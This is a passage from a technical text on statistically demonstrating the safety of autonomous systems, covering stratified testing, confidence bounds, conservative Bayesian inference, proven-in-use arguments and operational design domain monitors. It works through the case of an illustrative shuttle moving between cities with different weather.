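Once snow has a row in the profile, the operator needs a failure probability to put in it. If the shuttle's true failure probability in snow is p, the chance that it completes n snowy trips without a dangerous failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻³, this chance drops to 5% at n = 2,995, so about 3,000 failure-free trips in snow give 95% confidence that the failure probability there is at most 10⁻³. The illustrative shuttle, whose failure probability in snow is exactly 10⁻³, would pass this test only one time in twenty. It would need a considerably lower failure probability to have a good chance of passing.

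In city A, a single shuttle would make about 3 million ordinary trips in the time it took to make 3,000 snowy ones. At 50 trips a day, that would take 164 years. The number of snowy trips required also depends on the city. To keep snow from adding more than 10⁻⁶ to the overall failure probability, a bound of 10⁻³ on the failure probability in snow is enough in city A, but city B needs a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which requires about 60,000 failure-free snowy trips.

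The practical alternative is to test snow on purpose, in a simulator, on a test track or in a snowier place. In this kind of stratified testing, the number of tests in each condition does not have to follow the operational profile, provided that the analyst corrects for the difference afterwards. The correction multiplies each failure by a weight, which is the condition's operational probability divided by its test probability:

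w(c) = P(c) / P′(c)

Here P(c) is the share of condition c in operation and P′(c) is its share of the tests. The analyst adds up the weighted failures and divides by the total number of tests. The table shows the calculation for 3 million simulated trips with the illustrative shuttle, divided equally among the three kinds of weather. The failure counts are expected values.

| Weather | Test trips | Failures | Weight, city A | Weighted failures, city A | Weight, city B | Weighted failures, city B |
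| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.70 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Rain | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.297 | 2.97 | 0.3 | 3.00 |
| Snow | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 3.00 | 0.06 | 60.00 |
| All trips | 3,000,000 | 1,011 | | 8.67 | | 65.64 |

Without the weights, 1,011 failures in 3 million trips would give an estimated failure probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, more than 100 times too high for city A. Weighting the same test results gives the correct values of 2.89 × 10⁻⁶ for city A and 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ for city B. The operator does not have to repeat any tests for city B, as long as the snow in the tests resembles the snow in both cities.

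Strigini and Littlewood apply this reasoning to their control software with a critical temperature range. If the tester fixes the range's share of the tests at 1%, its share in operation, the sample is certain to include it. The tester can raise the share above 1% if failures are more likely or have worse consequences within the range than elsewhere.

To show the effect of giving a rare condition a higher share of the tests, they imagine a condition that also makes up 1% of use. The software fails one time in ten under this condition and never fails outside it. A proportional sample of 1,000 tests includes ten from this condition. The tester should see one failure on average, but has a 35% chance of seeing none and a 26% chance of seeing two or more. If the tester assigns 100 of the 1,000 tests to the condition, the expected number of failures is ten, with a 90% chance of seeing between 6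 and 15, so the estimate depends much less on luck.

Reweighting works only if the tester knows the probability of choosing each test. A hand-picked scenario has no such probability, so Strigini and Littlewood exclude hand-picked tests from the statistical estimate. They add that a cautious analyst might include only the hand-picked tests that fail. For the same reason, a suite that covers every listed scenario once does not provide a failure probability. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, observe that the remaining risk is unknown even after a vehicle achieves full coverage by some criterion.

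Simulated snow also has to produce failures at the same rate as real snow. Zhao and colleagues propose running comparable scenarios on the road and in the simulator, then checking whether the two estimated failure rates agree within a chosen tolerance. In their invented example, which counts near misses as failures, 17 of 500 road scenarios and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones fail. The simulator does not meet a tolerance of two percentage points with 95% confidence until its developers improve it. That tolerance is 20 times the illustrative shuttle's failure probability of 10⁻³ in snow, so such a test could not validate that probability. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that when failures are rare, small road samples usually contain none. Trust in the simulator then has to depend largely on its physical models and the quality of its development.

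### Whether directed tests are worth their cost

Testers often suspect that rarely used code, such as routines for recovering from a hardware fault, fails more often than the rest. Strigini and Littlewood agree that this happens, but they doubt that extra tests of such code are always worthwhile. The extra tests are worthwhile only if they are more likely than ordinary tests to find faults that matter in use. The testers' suspicion can also be wrong, and research has shown that many accepted signs of a risky module are misleading.

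Zhao and colleagues adapt an older mathematical model to show when each approach is better. In one version, the software has a single fault that affects only one of several conditions, and the tester divides a fixed number of tests equally among the conditions. If the affected condition is much rarer in operation than in the tests, the equal division is more likely to find the fault. If it is much more common in operation, random testing from the operational profile does better.

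Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that an early version of the shuttle's software has one fault and the tester can run 3,000 test trips. If the fault causes a failure on 1% of snowy trips, it is almost certain to appear when the trips are divided equally among the conditions, because 1,000 of them are then snowy. Random trips in city A have only a 3% chance of finding it. Fixing it would lower the overall failure probability there by 10⁻⁵. If the fault instead causes a failure on 0.1% of dry trips, random testing has a 93% chance of finding it, compared with 63% for the equal division. Fixing this fault would lower the failure probability by 9 × 10⁻⁴, or 90 times as much. An operator who runs only in city A and has no reason to suspect either fault should therefore keep many ordinary trips in the test plan.

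When the aim is to measure risk, the value of directed tests also depends on the profile. Under standard sampling theory, the estimate is most precise when each condition's share of the tests is proportional to its operational share times the standard deviation of one test result. For rare failures, this standard deviation is close to the square root of the failure probability. Strigini and Littlewood state the rule with the variance instead of the standard deviation, but for rare failures that version would be no more precise than testing in operational proportions. For the illustrative shuttle, the best plan in city A assigns 2.5% of the trips to snow and reduces the variance of the estimate by 46% compared with testing in operational proportions. In city B, the best plan assigns 35% to snow and reduces the variance by 85%. Both plans require a rough idea of the failure probabilities before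 testing begins.

The case for directed tests is strongest when a simulator can run trials quickly and there are good clues about where failures occur. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a controller to brake a simulated car in front of an obstacle, on a road with a patch of varying friction, and then searched for starting conditions that led to a failure. Random search needed an average of 30,298 simulated runs per failure, measured over ten failures. A search guided by a model of the failures seen during training needed 24, and one that sampled from an estimated distribution of failures needed 6.

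In a longer experiment with 100 failures, random search needed 22,252 runs on average to find a failure. A random test as long as the controller's training, which was 15,000 runs, would have about an even chance of finding nothing, and a developer might conclude that the controller was safe. But guided search gives no failure probability unless the tester also knows the weights. In these experiments, the estimate of about one failure in every 20,000 to 30,000 attempts came only from the random runs.

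Statistical testing sometimes adds little cost because the test equipment already exists. Strigini and Littlewood report on statistical tests of the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The test equipment and a satisfactory reactor simulator were expensive to build, but licensing required dynamic testing anyway, and managing the tests statistically added little.

### Estimating what is still unseen

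However long the list, some of the conditions in a future service will be missing from both the list and the record. A statistical method can estimate how often they will arise. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of conditions seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations:

P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

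This works because the condition of a randomly chosen observation is new to the rest of the record only if it appears exactly once. The share of such observations, N₁ / N, therefore indicates how often one more observation would bring a new condition.

Suppose the shuttle's operator labels each of 10,000 trips in city A by its most unusual feature, such as "roadworks" or "loose dog", and 12 labels appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next trip's label will be new is 12 / 10,000, or 0.12%. If the shuttle failed on every such trip, unseen conditions would add 1.2 × 10⁻³ to its failure probability, more than 400 times the illustrative total for city A. To claim that they add less than 10⁻⁶, the operator would need grounds to believe that the shuttle fails on fewer than one in 1,200 of these trips, for example because it reliably stops when it meets something unfamiliar.

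This calculation gives only a rough ceiling, because the count of 12 could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance. The estimate also depends on the labels. If the operator recorded only "dry", "rain" and "snow", and each occurred several times, the estimate would be zero, although the shuttle might still meet many unfamiliar objects. The operator should therefore choose labels before counting, and make them detailed enough to capture differences that could affect safety.

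Counting by trip also causes an error when conditions cluster. A single snowy day adds 50 snowy trips to the record, so snow goes from never seen to seen 50 times and does not count as a condition seen once. Counting by day corrects this. The 10,000 trips cover 200 days, so if six features appeared on only one day each, the operator should expect 6 / 200 = 0.03 new features per day, or about one a month.

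The estimate also assumes that the next trip comes from the same distribution as the record, so we cannot use city A's count for city B. Similarly, an estimate based on trips recorded before electric scooters went on sale could not have allowed for them, no matter how long the record was.

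## How far past evidence supports use in new conditions

An operator needs to know what a record shows about one city before applying that record to another. A good system usually has a long record with no dangerous failures. Dividing failures by demands would then give a failure probability of zero, which is too optimistic, so engineers calculate an upper bound instead.

### The 3/n rule

The calculation for snowy trips started from a failure probability and gave the number of failure-free trips needed to support it. With an existing record of n independent demands, the same formula gives the upper bound, which is the failure probability q that satisfies

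(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −2.996. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

If a system has handled n demands without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of failure per demand is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that record. The 99% bound is about 4.6/n. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻³, slightly more than the 4,600 that the 99% bound requires.

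Suppose the illustrative shuttle completes 300,000 trips in city A without a dangerous failure. The 95% upper bound on the probability of a dangerous failure is 10⁻⁵ per trip. At 50 trips a day, one shuttle would need more than 16 years to complete these trips, so the operator would need a fleet. Even with a fleet, the true failure probability of 2.89 × 10⁻⁶ per trip gives only a 42% chance of completing all 300,000 trips without a dangerous failure.

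Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list the conditions that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, attaches to this kind of calculation:

- The test demands have the same distribution as the demands in operation.
- The outcome of one test does not affect another.
- The testers have an adequate way to detect any failure.
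- There are more than 100 tests.
- None of the tests fails.

A reactor protection system can meet the second condition because it normally resets after each shutdown. It can also meet the third fairly easily, since every simulated accident should produce a shutdown. The first condition fails as soon as the shuttle moves to a city with different weather.

### The frequency-ratio bound

A change in the weather does not make the old bound worthless. For each condition c, divide its share of trips in city B by its share in city A, and let r be the largest of these ratios. If the failure probability within each condition stays the same, then

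P_B(failure) = Σ P_B(c) × q(c) ≤ Σ r × P_A(c) × q(c) = r × P_A(failure)

The failure probability therefore rises by at most a factor of r. For the illustrative shuttle, the ratio is 0.98 for dry weather, 1.01 for rain and 20 for snow. The largest of these is r, so the bound of 10⁻⁵ in city A becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴ in city B. The confidence level remains 95%, because the inequality holds whatever the failure probability is in each kind of weather.

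The operator can do this calculation from the two profiles alone, without knowing where the shuttle fails. The result is conservative, because the shuttle's risk would rise 20-fold only if all its failures in city A happened in snow. The actual increase is about 7.6-fold.

If city A's record contains no snow, the ratio for snow is infinite and the record gives no bound on failures in snow. The operator knows only that 2% of trips are in snow, so failures in snow can affect at most 2% of all trips, which is 2,000 times the bound in city A.

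The result also depends on how finely the operator divides the conditions. Suppose one snowy trip in ten takes place at night in city A, but one in two does in city B. Snowy night trips then make up 0.01% of all trips in city A and 1% in city B, so r is 100. If the shuttle drives worse in snow at night than by day, the correct ratio is 100, and 20 is too optimistic. Errors in the old profile also change the result. If the true share of snow in city A were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the ratio for snow would double.

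### Bounds from the actual test counts

A tester who has seen failures can reweight the test results to match a new operational profile. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes this when existing tests do not follow the modelled conditions of use. It puts a large-sample confidence interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂/n), around the observed failure rate p̂. If no test failed, p̂ is zero and the interval has no width, even if only a few tests were run.

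Bishop and Povyakalo solve the failure-free case. Suppose condition i has nᵢ tests, an unknown failure probability qᵢ and a share pᵢ of the new profile. Their 95% bound follows in three steps:

1. The chance of no failures is the product of all the terms (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ. Keep every combination of failure probabilities for which this chance is at least 5%.
2. Since (1 − q)ⁿ is never larger than e^(−qn), every combination kept satisfies Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ 3.
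3. Find the largest value of Σ pᵢqᵢ under this limit. Raising qᵢ uses up the limit at a rate of nᵢ and adds to the total at a rate of pᵢ, so the worst case puts all the failure probability in the condition with the largest pᵢ/nᵢ.

The bound is therefore

3 × max(pᵢ/nᵢ)

This formula applies if the worst condition has at least three tests. With fewer, that condition's failure probability reaches 1, so it contributes its whole share pᵢ and the rest of the limit goes to the next-worst condition.

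If 300 of the shuttle's 300,000 trips in city A were snowy, the bound for city B is 3 × 0.02/300, or 2 × 10⁻⁴, as before. Bishop and Povyakalo interpret such a result as a smaller number of relevant tests. Here, the record is equivalent to 15,000 trips in city B's proportions, including all 300 snowy ones. The formula uses actual test counts, so the operator can also add tests in chosen conditions. Another 5,700 failure-free trips in snow, less than 2% of the current total, would bring the bound for city B back to about 10⁻⁵.

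In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, with six tests in the rarest class. The bound is 0.001 if operation has the same proportions. If the rarest class instead makes up 10.2% of demands, 51 times its share of the tests, the bound rises to 0.051. An exact numerical solution gives 0.040, so the simpler formula is conservative. With 300 extra tests of that class, the worst case is about 2.3 times the original bound. Some increase remains because another class's share could instead rise by ten percentage points. Adding 300 tests to every class removes this increase.

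*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) also updates a risk estimate when monitoring shows a change in the profile, then adds tests to hold the risk steady or reduce it. It assigns a failure probability of 1/(t + 2) to a class with t failure-free tests. For the shuttle in city B, this would give 7.3 × 10⁻⁵, about a third of Bishop and Povyakalo's bound. This formula gives the average failure probability after the tests, assuming that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely before them. It is hard to see why an assessor would make that assumption about a shuttle, or any system good enough to test on the road.

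### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes 95% confidence as a chance of more than 19 in 20 that the claimed property holds. This reading is common, but the 3/n rule does not support it, because the rule gives the chance of a clean record if the system is bad. To get the chance that the system is bad given a clean record, an assessor also needs a prior distribution, which describes how likely each failure probability seemed beforehand.

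Bayes' theorem then updates the prior. If F is the prior distribution of the unknown failure probability X, and n demands have passed without failure, the probability that X is at most p is

P(X ≤ p | n) = ∫₀ᵖ (1 − x)ⁿ dF(x) / ∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ dF(x)

Choosing F is the difficult part. Few assessors can justify a complete distribution, and with no failures in the data, the answer can depend heavily on details of F they chose for convenience. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids this choice by taking the least favourable result over all prior distributions that satisfy a few stated constraints.

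Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from one main belief, that the failure probability is at most an engineering goal ε, with confidence θ. The goal is stricter than the bound p they want to demonstrate. When there are no failures, we can find the worst prior as follows:

1. The assessor's confidence θ has to lie on values up to ε. The least favourable place is exactly at ε, because a good system with that failure probability is the least likely to produce a clean record.
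2. The remaining 1 − θ can lie anywhere above ε. The least favourable place is just above p, because a system there fails the requirement but is as likely as an unacceptable system can be to produce a clean record.
3. Bayes' theorem with these two points gives the lowest possible confidence:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the shuttle's assessor is 90% confident before any trips that the failure probability in city A is at most 3 × 10⁻⁶. After about 107,000 failure-free trips, the assessor could be 95% confident that it is at most 10⁻⁵, compared with 300,000 trips under the 3/n rule. With only 10% prior confidence in the 3 × 10⁻⁶ bound, the assessor would need about 735,000.

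Zhao and colleagues show the same pattern for fatal accidents. US human drivers averaged 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile in 2013. A classical calculation from the RAND Corporation requires 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that an automated vehicle is at least as safe. CBI requires 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer, and 476 million with 10% prior confidence.

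The saving comes entirely from the prior confidence, so it is only as sound as the verification, simulation or experience with similar systems behind that confidence. CBI also cannot support any bound stricter than the goal ε, even after unlimited testing, because the constraints don't distinguish a system at ε from a better one. The least favourable prior also depends on the measure being calculated. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one measure, such as confidence in a bound, to calculate another, such as the expected failure rate, can produce overly optimistic results.

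### The belief that new conditions are no worse

CBI can apply evidence from one environment to another by using the assessor's confidence that the new environment is no worse than the old. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a vehicle moves to a second city after 69 million fatality-free miles in the first, and the assessor wants the same 95% confidence there. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no worse, the vehicle needs no new miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the vehicle needs about 19 million new miles, more than a quarter of the original test. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million.

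More miles in the first city reduce the number of new miles required, but only up to a point. If the record there becomes extremely long, the least favourable explanation is that the vehicle is almost perfect in the first city and inadequate in the second, so the number of new miles required starts to rise again.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, published in August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply this approach to their example of a car's change from winter to summer driving. They write X_A and X_B for the failure probabilities per scenario in winter and summer, and set three constraints:

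- P(X_A ≤ ε) = θ
- P(X_B ≤ ε) = θ
- P(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ

Their theorem defines the confidence in a summer bound p as the lowest posterior probability of X_B ≤ p over all priors that satisfy these constraints. In the numerical example, ε is 10⁻⁴, p is 10⁻³, θ is 0.8 and φ is 0.9. They report that, with 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence rises from 0.844 without any winter evidence to about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They conclude that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

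They omit the proof, and the confidence figures do not hold as lower bounds under the constraints as printed. The following prior satisfies all three:

| Prior probability | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 0 | just above 10⁻³ |
| 10% | just above 10⁻³ | the same as in winter |

With 200 summer scenarios, this prior gives a confidence of 0.827 without winter evidence and 0.847 with 1,000 winter scenarios. A guaranteed lower bound cannot be higher than either figure. The exchange rate is more plausible. Without winter evidence, raising confidence from 0.827 to 0.847 takes about 160 extra summer scenarios, so 120 is at least the right order of magnitude. The paper also describes the benefit of old evidence as levelling off, but with 10,000 winter scenarios the same prior gives a confidence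 of only 0.755, which matches the reversal that Zhao and colleagues found.

A larger problem is justifying the value of φ. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base their 90% on the fall in adverse scenarios from winter to summer, but they give no calculation connecting the two, and a smaller share of adverse scenarios does not guarantee a lower risk. In a hypothetical city C, it rains on 5% of the shuttle's trips and snows on 1%. Bad weather affects 6% of trips, compared with 10% in city A, but the illustrative failure probability is 1.14 × 10⁻⁵, about four times that of city A.

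The example also involves a move to milder conditions, where the belief is easiest to defend. An operator moving the shuttle from city B to city A could use the method. For a move from A to B, the belief is false, and the weather statistics should already have made the operator doubt it.

### What the log leaves out

All these methods assume that the log contains everything relevant about past failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine what happens when the log leaves out relevant details. Their example is a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre, but the log may record only that it failed, not how.

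Knowing the type of each error makes no difference while there are no failures, but it can matter enormously after one. Suppose the assessor's constraints allow for a good monitor that practically never makes one type of error. If the log contains an error of that type, the least favourable conclusion is that the monitor is bad, and no number of later successes restores the lost confidence. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred would conclude that a finite number of successes is enough to restore it.

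The gap is smaller if the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each type of error. Even so, after a record of about 9 × 10¹¹ classifications and one failure, Salako and Muhammad calculate that restoring confidence takes about 10¹³ more successes, roughly 1,000 times the number from an analysis without error types. The factor of 1,000 comes from extreme records and worst-case priors, so it is not a general correction, but it shows that a conservative method can give optimistic results when the data lack detail. To avoid this, they calculate the confidence for every possible division of the failures into types and take the lowest.

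Wrong labels are a separate problem that the model leaves out. When a monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it, usually in simulation, and the reconstruction can be wrong.

Demands may also depend on one another in ways the log doesn't show. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses CBI to include doubts about independence in the assessment. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, any such doubt lowers the confidence, and as the clean record grows, the confidence first rises and eventually falls towards zero. A very long clean record may then be evidence only that conditions stayed easy, as they may have for a shuttle that has run through one dry summer.

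### Staged deployment

New systems often start on a small scale because nobody can be sure the safety claim is correct. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) shows how much this doubt matters. Suppose assessors are 99% confident that the probability of failure per demand is at most 10⁻⁹, and certain that it is at most 10⁻³. The probability that the system fails on the next demand is then at most 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of this bound comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so a claim of 10⁻¹⁰ with the same confidence would hardly reduce it.

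Safe operation gradually reduces this doubt and can justify more operation. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much more. In the simplest version, the assessor has a prior probability P that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. If it does have such faults, its failure probability q is unknown. After T past demands without a mishap, the chance of completing S more is

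[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T+S)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

CBI uses the value of q that makes this chance smallest. The resulting minimum depends only on the ratio of S to T. If P is 0.92 and the operator requires a 95% chance of no mishap, S can be up to about five times T. Bishop and colleagues call this limit on S the confidence horizon.

In one of their cases, a company runs five vehicles for 24 months without a mishap, which gives 120 vehicle-months of experience and a horizon of 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to use this up. But the company then starts adding ten vehicles a month, so after t months the fleet has used 5t + 5t² vehicle-months, which reaches 600 after about ten months. If the company instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and then ten, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

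This lets the operator choose how quickly to expand, but it depends on strict conditions. A 92% probability of having no dangerous faults might be credible for a simple emergency-braking monitor in a mine, but not for a complete driving system that relies on machine learning. For such systems, Bishop and colleagues suggest starting from confidence in a very low failure probability instead of zero. This approach works only for a limited period unless other evidence accumulates. A single mishap ends the argument because it proves that the system has a dangerous fault.

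Future conditions must also match past ones. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter performance, and note that one test vehicle cannot sample every region where a later fleet will drive. If the shuttle's operator opened the route in city B in May, the confidence horizon should end before the first snow, even if the formula gave a longer one.

### "Proven in use"

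Safety standards allow developers to rely on earlier operation under provisions often called "proven in use". Annex D in part 7 of IEC 61508 gives guidance on evaluating existing software from its operating history. Ladkin explains that the mathematics requires past and future inputs to have identical distributions and every failure to have been detected and recorded, including any masked by another failure.

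Ladkin gives an example of why "very similar" is not enough. In some software, a particular combination of inputs activates a maintenance mode in which the normal safety function does not work. The supplier's operating history usually contains no examples of this mode. If the combination occurs occasionally in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the two input distributions differ at only one point. The ratio r in the frequency-ratio bound is infinite in this case.

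A relevant condition can also be missing from the record because nobody thinks it matters. In another of Ladkin's cases, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

Ladkin especially criticizes the annex's claim that its approach suits operating systems. A client might have 100 million failure-free hours on record, seemingly enough to claim fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. But each run from start-up to shutdown contains a sequence of inputs that has probably never occurred before, and Ladkin argues that the same sequences would have to occur in future. This is too strict, because statistical inference requires new demands to come from the same distribution as the old ones, not to repeat them, and no two shuttle trips are identical either. But the client would still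 have to show that the distributions match, which may be close to impossible for an operating system with such varied uses.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, also sets requirements for a proven-in-use argument, in the part titled *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes*. The worked example in part 10 (ISO, 2012) defines the candidate component, analyses changes and sets target values. The analysis has to cover changes in the conditions of use as well as in the component. Ariane 5's inertial reference system was nearly the same as Ariane 4's, so analysing the unit alone would have raised little concern.

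Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that these standards do not say how much weight old evidence should have after a change, so in practice assessors often reuse all of it or none. In the shuttle example, reusing all of it would mean applying the 10⁻⁵ bound to city B, where the true failure probability is more than twice that. Discarding it would mean running another 300,000 trips, most of them on dry roads, where the shuttle already has a long record.

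## Setting limits on where and when the system may operate

The shuttle's operator can keep most of the value of city A's record by not running the shuttle in city B when it snows. Without the snowy trips, 89.8% of city B's trips are in dry weather and 10.2% are in rain. The largest frequency ratio falls from 20 to 1.03, so the illustrative bound of 10⁻⁵ from city A becomes 1.03 × 10⁻⁵ in city B instead of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The actual failure probability falls from 2.19 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.92 × 10⁻⁶ per trip. Leaving snow out of the profile gave the same 1.92 × 10⁻⁶, but that figure was wrong while the shuttle was still driving in snow and is correct only if the shuttle stays in the depot when it snows.

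### How engineers write an ODD

SAE J3016, a standard that defines terms for driving automation, gives examples of the restrictions an operational design domain (ODD) can contain: limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. It does not prescribe a format for these restrictions.

The British specification BSI PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) later filled this gap. Both sort the attributes of an ODD under three headings. Scenery covers fixed things such as road types, junctions, bridges and roadworks. Environmental conditions cover weather, fog, smoke, light and connectivity, which includes satellite positioning. (Ladkin's software that stopped working near a GPS jammer had an undeclared limit of this kind.) Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle's own motion.

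Each attribute then needs a permitted range, preferably in measurable units. Two dispatchers may disagree about whether rain is heavy, but they can both read 20 mm per hour on a gauge. The ODD also has to list forbidden combinations, because a system may cope with heavy rain by day and light rain at night but not with heavy rain at night.

A short ODD for the shuttle in city B might look like this, with invented limits:

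| Heading | Permitted | Forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenery | The mapped route and the depot, on dry or wet asphalt | Snow, slush or ice on the road; diversions |
| Environment | Day and night; rain up to 20 mm per hour; visibility of at least 100 m | Snowfall |
| Dynamic elements | Cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians, including people who cross away from crosswalks; shuttle speed up to 30 km/h | Processions and other street events |
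| Combinations | | Wet road with a surface temperature below 1 °C; rain above 10 mm per hour after dark |

The arithmetic in this section assumes that the limits other than snow exclude too few trips to matter.

Pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks are in the permitted column because forbidding them would not keep them off the road. An exclusion works only if the operator can avoid the condition or the shuttle can detect it early enough to respond. Otherwise the shuttle will meet the condition, and the developers may not have tested for it.

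Whoever writes the ODD must also decide whether conditions it does not mention fall inside or outside it. Treating them as outside is the cautious choice, but a monitor cannot check for a condition that nobody has named.

In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "ODD" for those of the learned component inside it. EASA wants the ODD to include each parameter's distribution as well as its range, so its ODD already contains part of an operational profile. It also wants the ODD to include dependencies between parameters. For example, a camera that locates runways might be allowed to work from further away in clear air than in haze.

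### From written limits to a monitor

An ODD monitor checks at runtime whether the system is within its stated limits. For each attribute, the engineer must choose a source of measurements, a margin before the limit, how long a breach may last, and the signal that follows. The table shows possible choices for the illustrative shuttle.

| Limit | Source | Monitor acts at | Breach tolerated | Signal |
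| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No snowfall, before departure | Forecast and city weather station | 5% chance of snow within the hour | None | Hold in depot |
| No snowfall, during a trip | Camera and lidar (a laser scanner) | First detection | 5 seconds | Stop |
| Visibility of at least 100 m | Roadside sensor and lidar range | 150 m | 10 seconds | Slow down, then stop below 100 m |
| Wet road at 1 °C or above | Infrared thermometer and rain sensor | 3 °C | 30 seconds | Finish the trip, then end service |
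| On the mapped route | Satellite positioning and lidar map | 0.3 m from the edge of the lane | 1 second | Stop |
| No street events | City events calendar | Event listed for that day | None | Hold in depot |

Some attributes are easier to check from outside the vehicle. A shuttle's sensors cannot detect snow that will arrive in half an hour, but a forecast may predict it. Holding the shuttle in its depot when snow is forecast avoids the risk of stopping in traffic. The on-board sensors then only have to detect snow that the forecast missed.

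**Margin.** The margin has to cover the measurement error and any change in the condition while the shuttle responds:

margin = measurement error + fastest expected change × response time

Suppose the thermometer is accurate to 0.5 °C, the road surface cools by at most 3 °C per hour, and the shuttle may need 30 minutes to finish its trip and return to the depot. The margin is 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2 °C, so the monitor acts at 3 °C to keep the shuttle from operating below the limit of 1 °C.

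Wider margins reduce service. If the forecast rule stopped every snowy trip in city B but also 6% of the others, the operator would cancel about three harmless trips for every snowy one. Staff might then start to override the monitor.

A monitor that reacts to every reading would stop the shuttle repeatedly. If the snow detector wrongly reported snow in 1% of seconds, it would do so about 12 times in a 20-minute trip. Requiring the detector to report snow for five consecutive seconds before the shuttle stops would almost eliminate these false alarms if the errors were independent, but a dirty lens could cause a long run of errors. The shuttle would also travel 42 m at 30 km/h during the five-second delay.

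The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows for brief errors of this kind in automated valet parking. A vehicle that only appears to leave its ODD, for example because of a temporary positioning error, may continue once the system confirms that it is inside.

The shuttle's monitor can send a signal to hold the shuttle before departure, restrict its speed or remaining service, or stop it. Each signal must lead to an action that the shuttle or its staff can complete safely in the time left.

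### Road grip and blocked cameras

Some attributes matter a great deal for safety but have no direct sensor. Road grip is the most obvious one for a shuttle. The friction coefficient μ sets the strongest possible braking, which is μ × g, where g is 9.81 m/s². With one second of reaction time, the stopping distance from speed v is

d = v × 1 s + v² / (2μg)

On a road with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.41, the shuttle can brake at 4 m/s² and stop from 30 km/h within 17 m. With μ = 0.15, which is plausible on ice or packed snow, it needs 32 m to stop.

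A vehicle can measure how much grip it is using but not how much more is available until its wheels start to slip. Braking gently at 1 m/s² shows only that μ is at least 0.10. For vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) normally limits horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s², with exceptions such as emergencies. Braking the shuttle at that limit would still show only that μ is at least 0.24. Normal driving therefore cannot show that an emergency stop at 4 m/s² is possible.

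Engineers have to infer grip from other measurements instead. The shuttle's rule about wet roads below 1 °C uses wetness and temperature as a proxy. It would miss oil or wet leaves on a warm day, and it would stop the shuttle on some cold roads that the city had already salted. Reports of wheel slip from other vehicles could correct some of these errors. The operator could also lower the speed limit so that safety depends less on knowing the grip. At about 21 km/h, the shuttle could stop within 17 m even with μ = 0.15.

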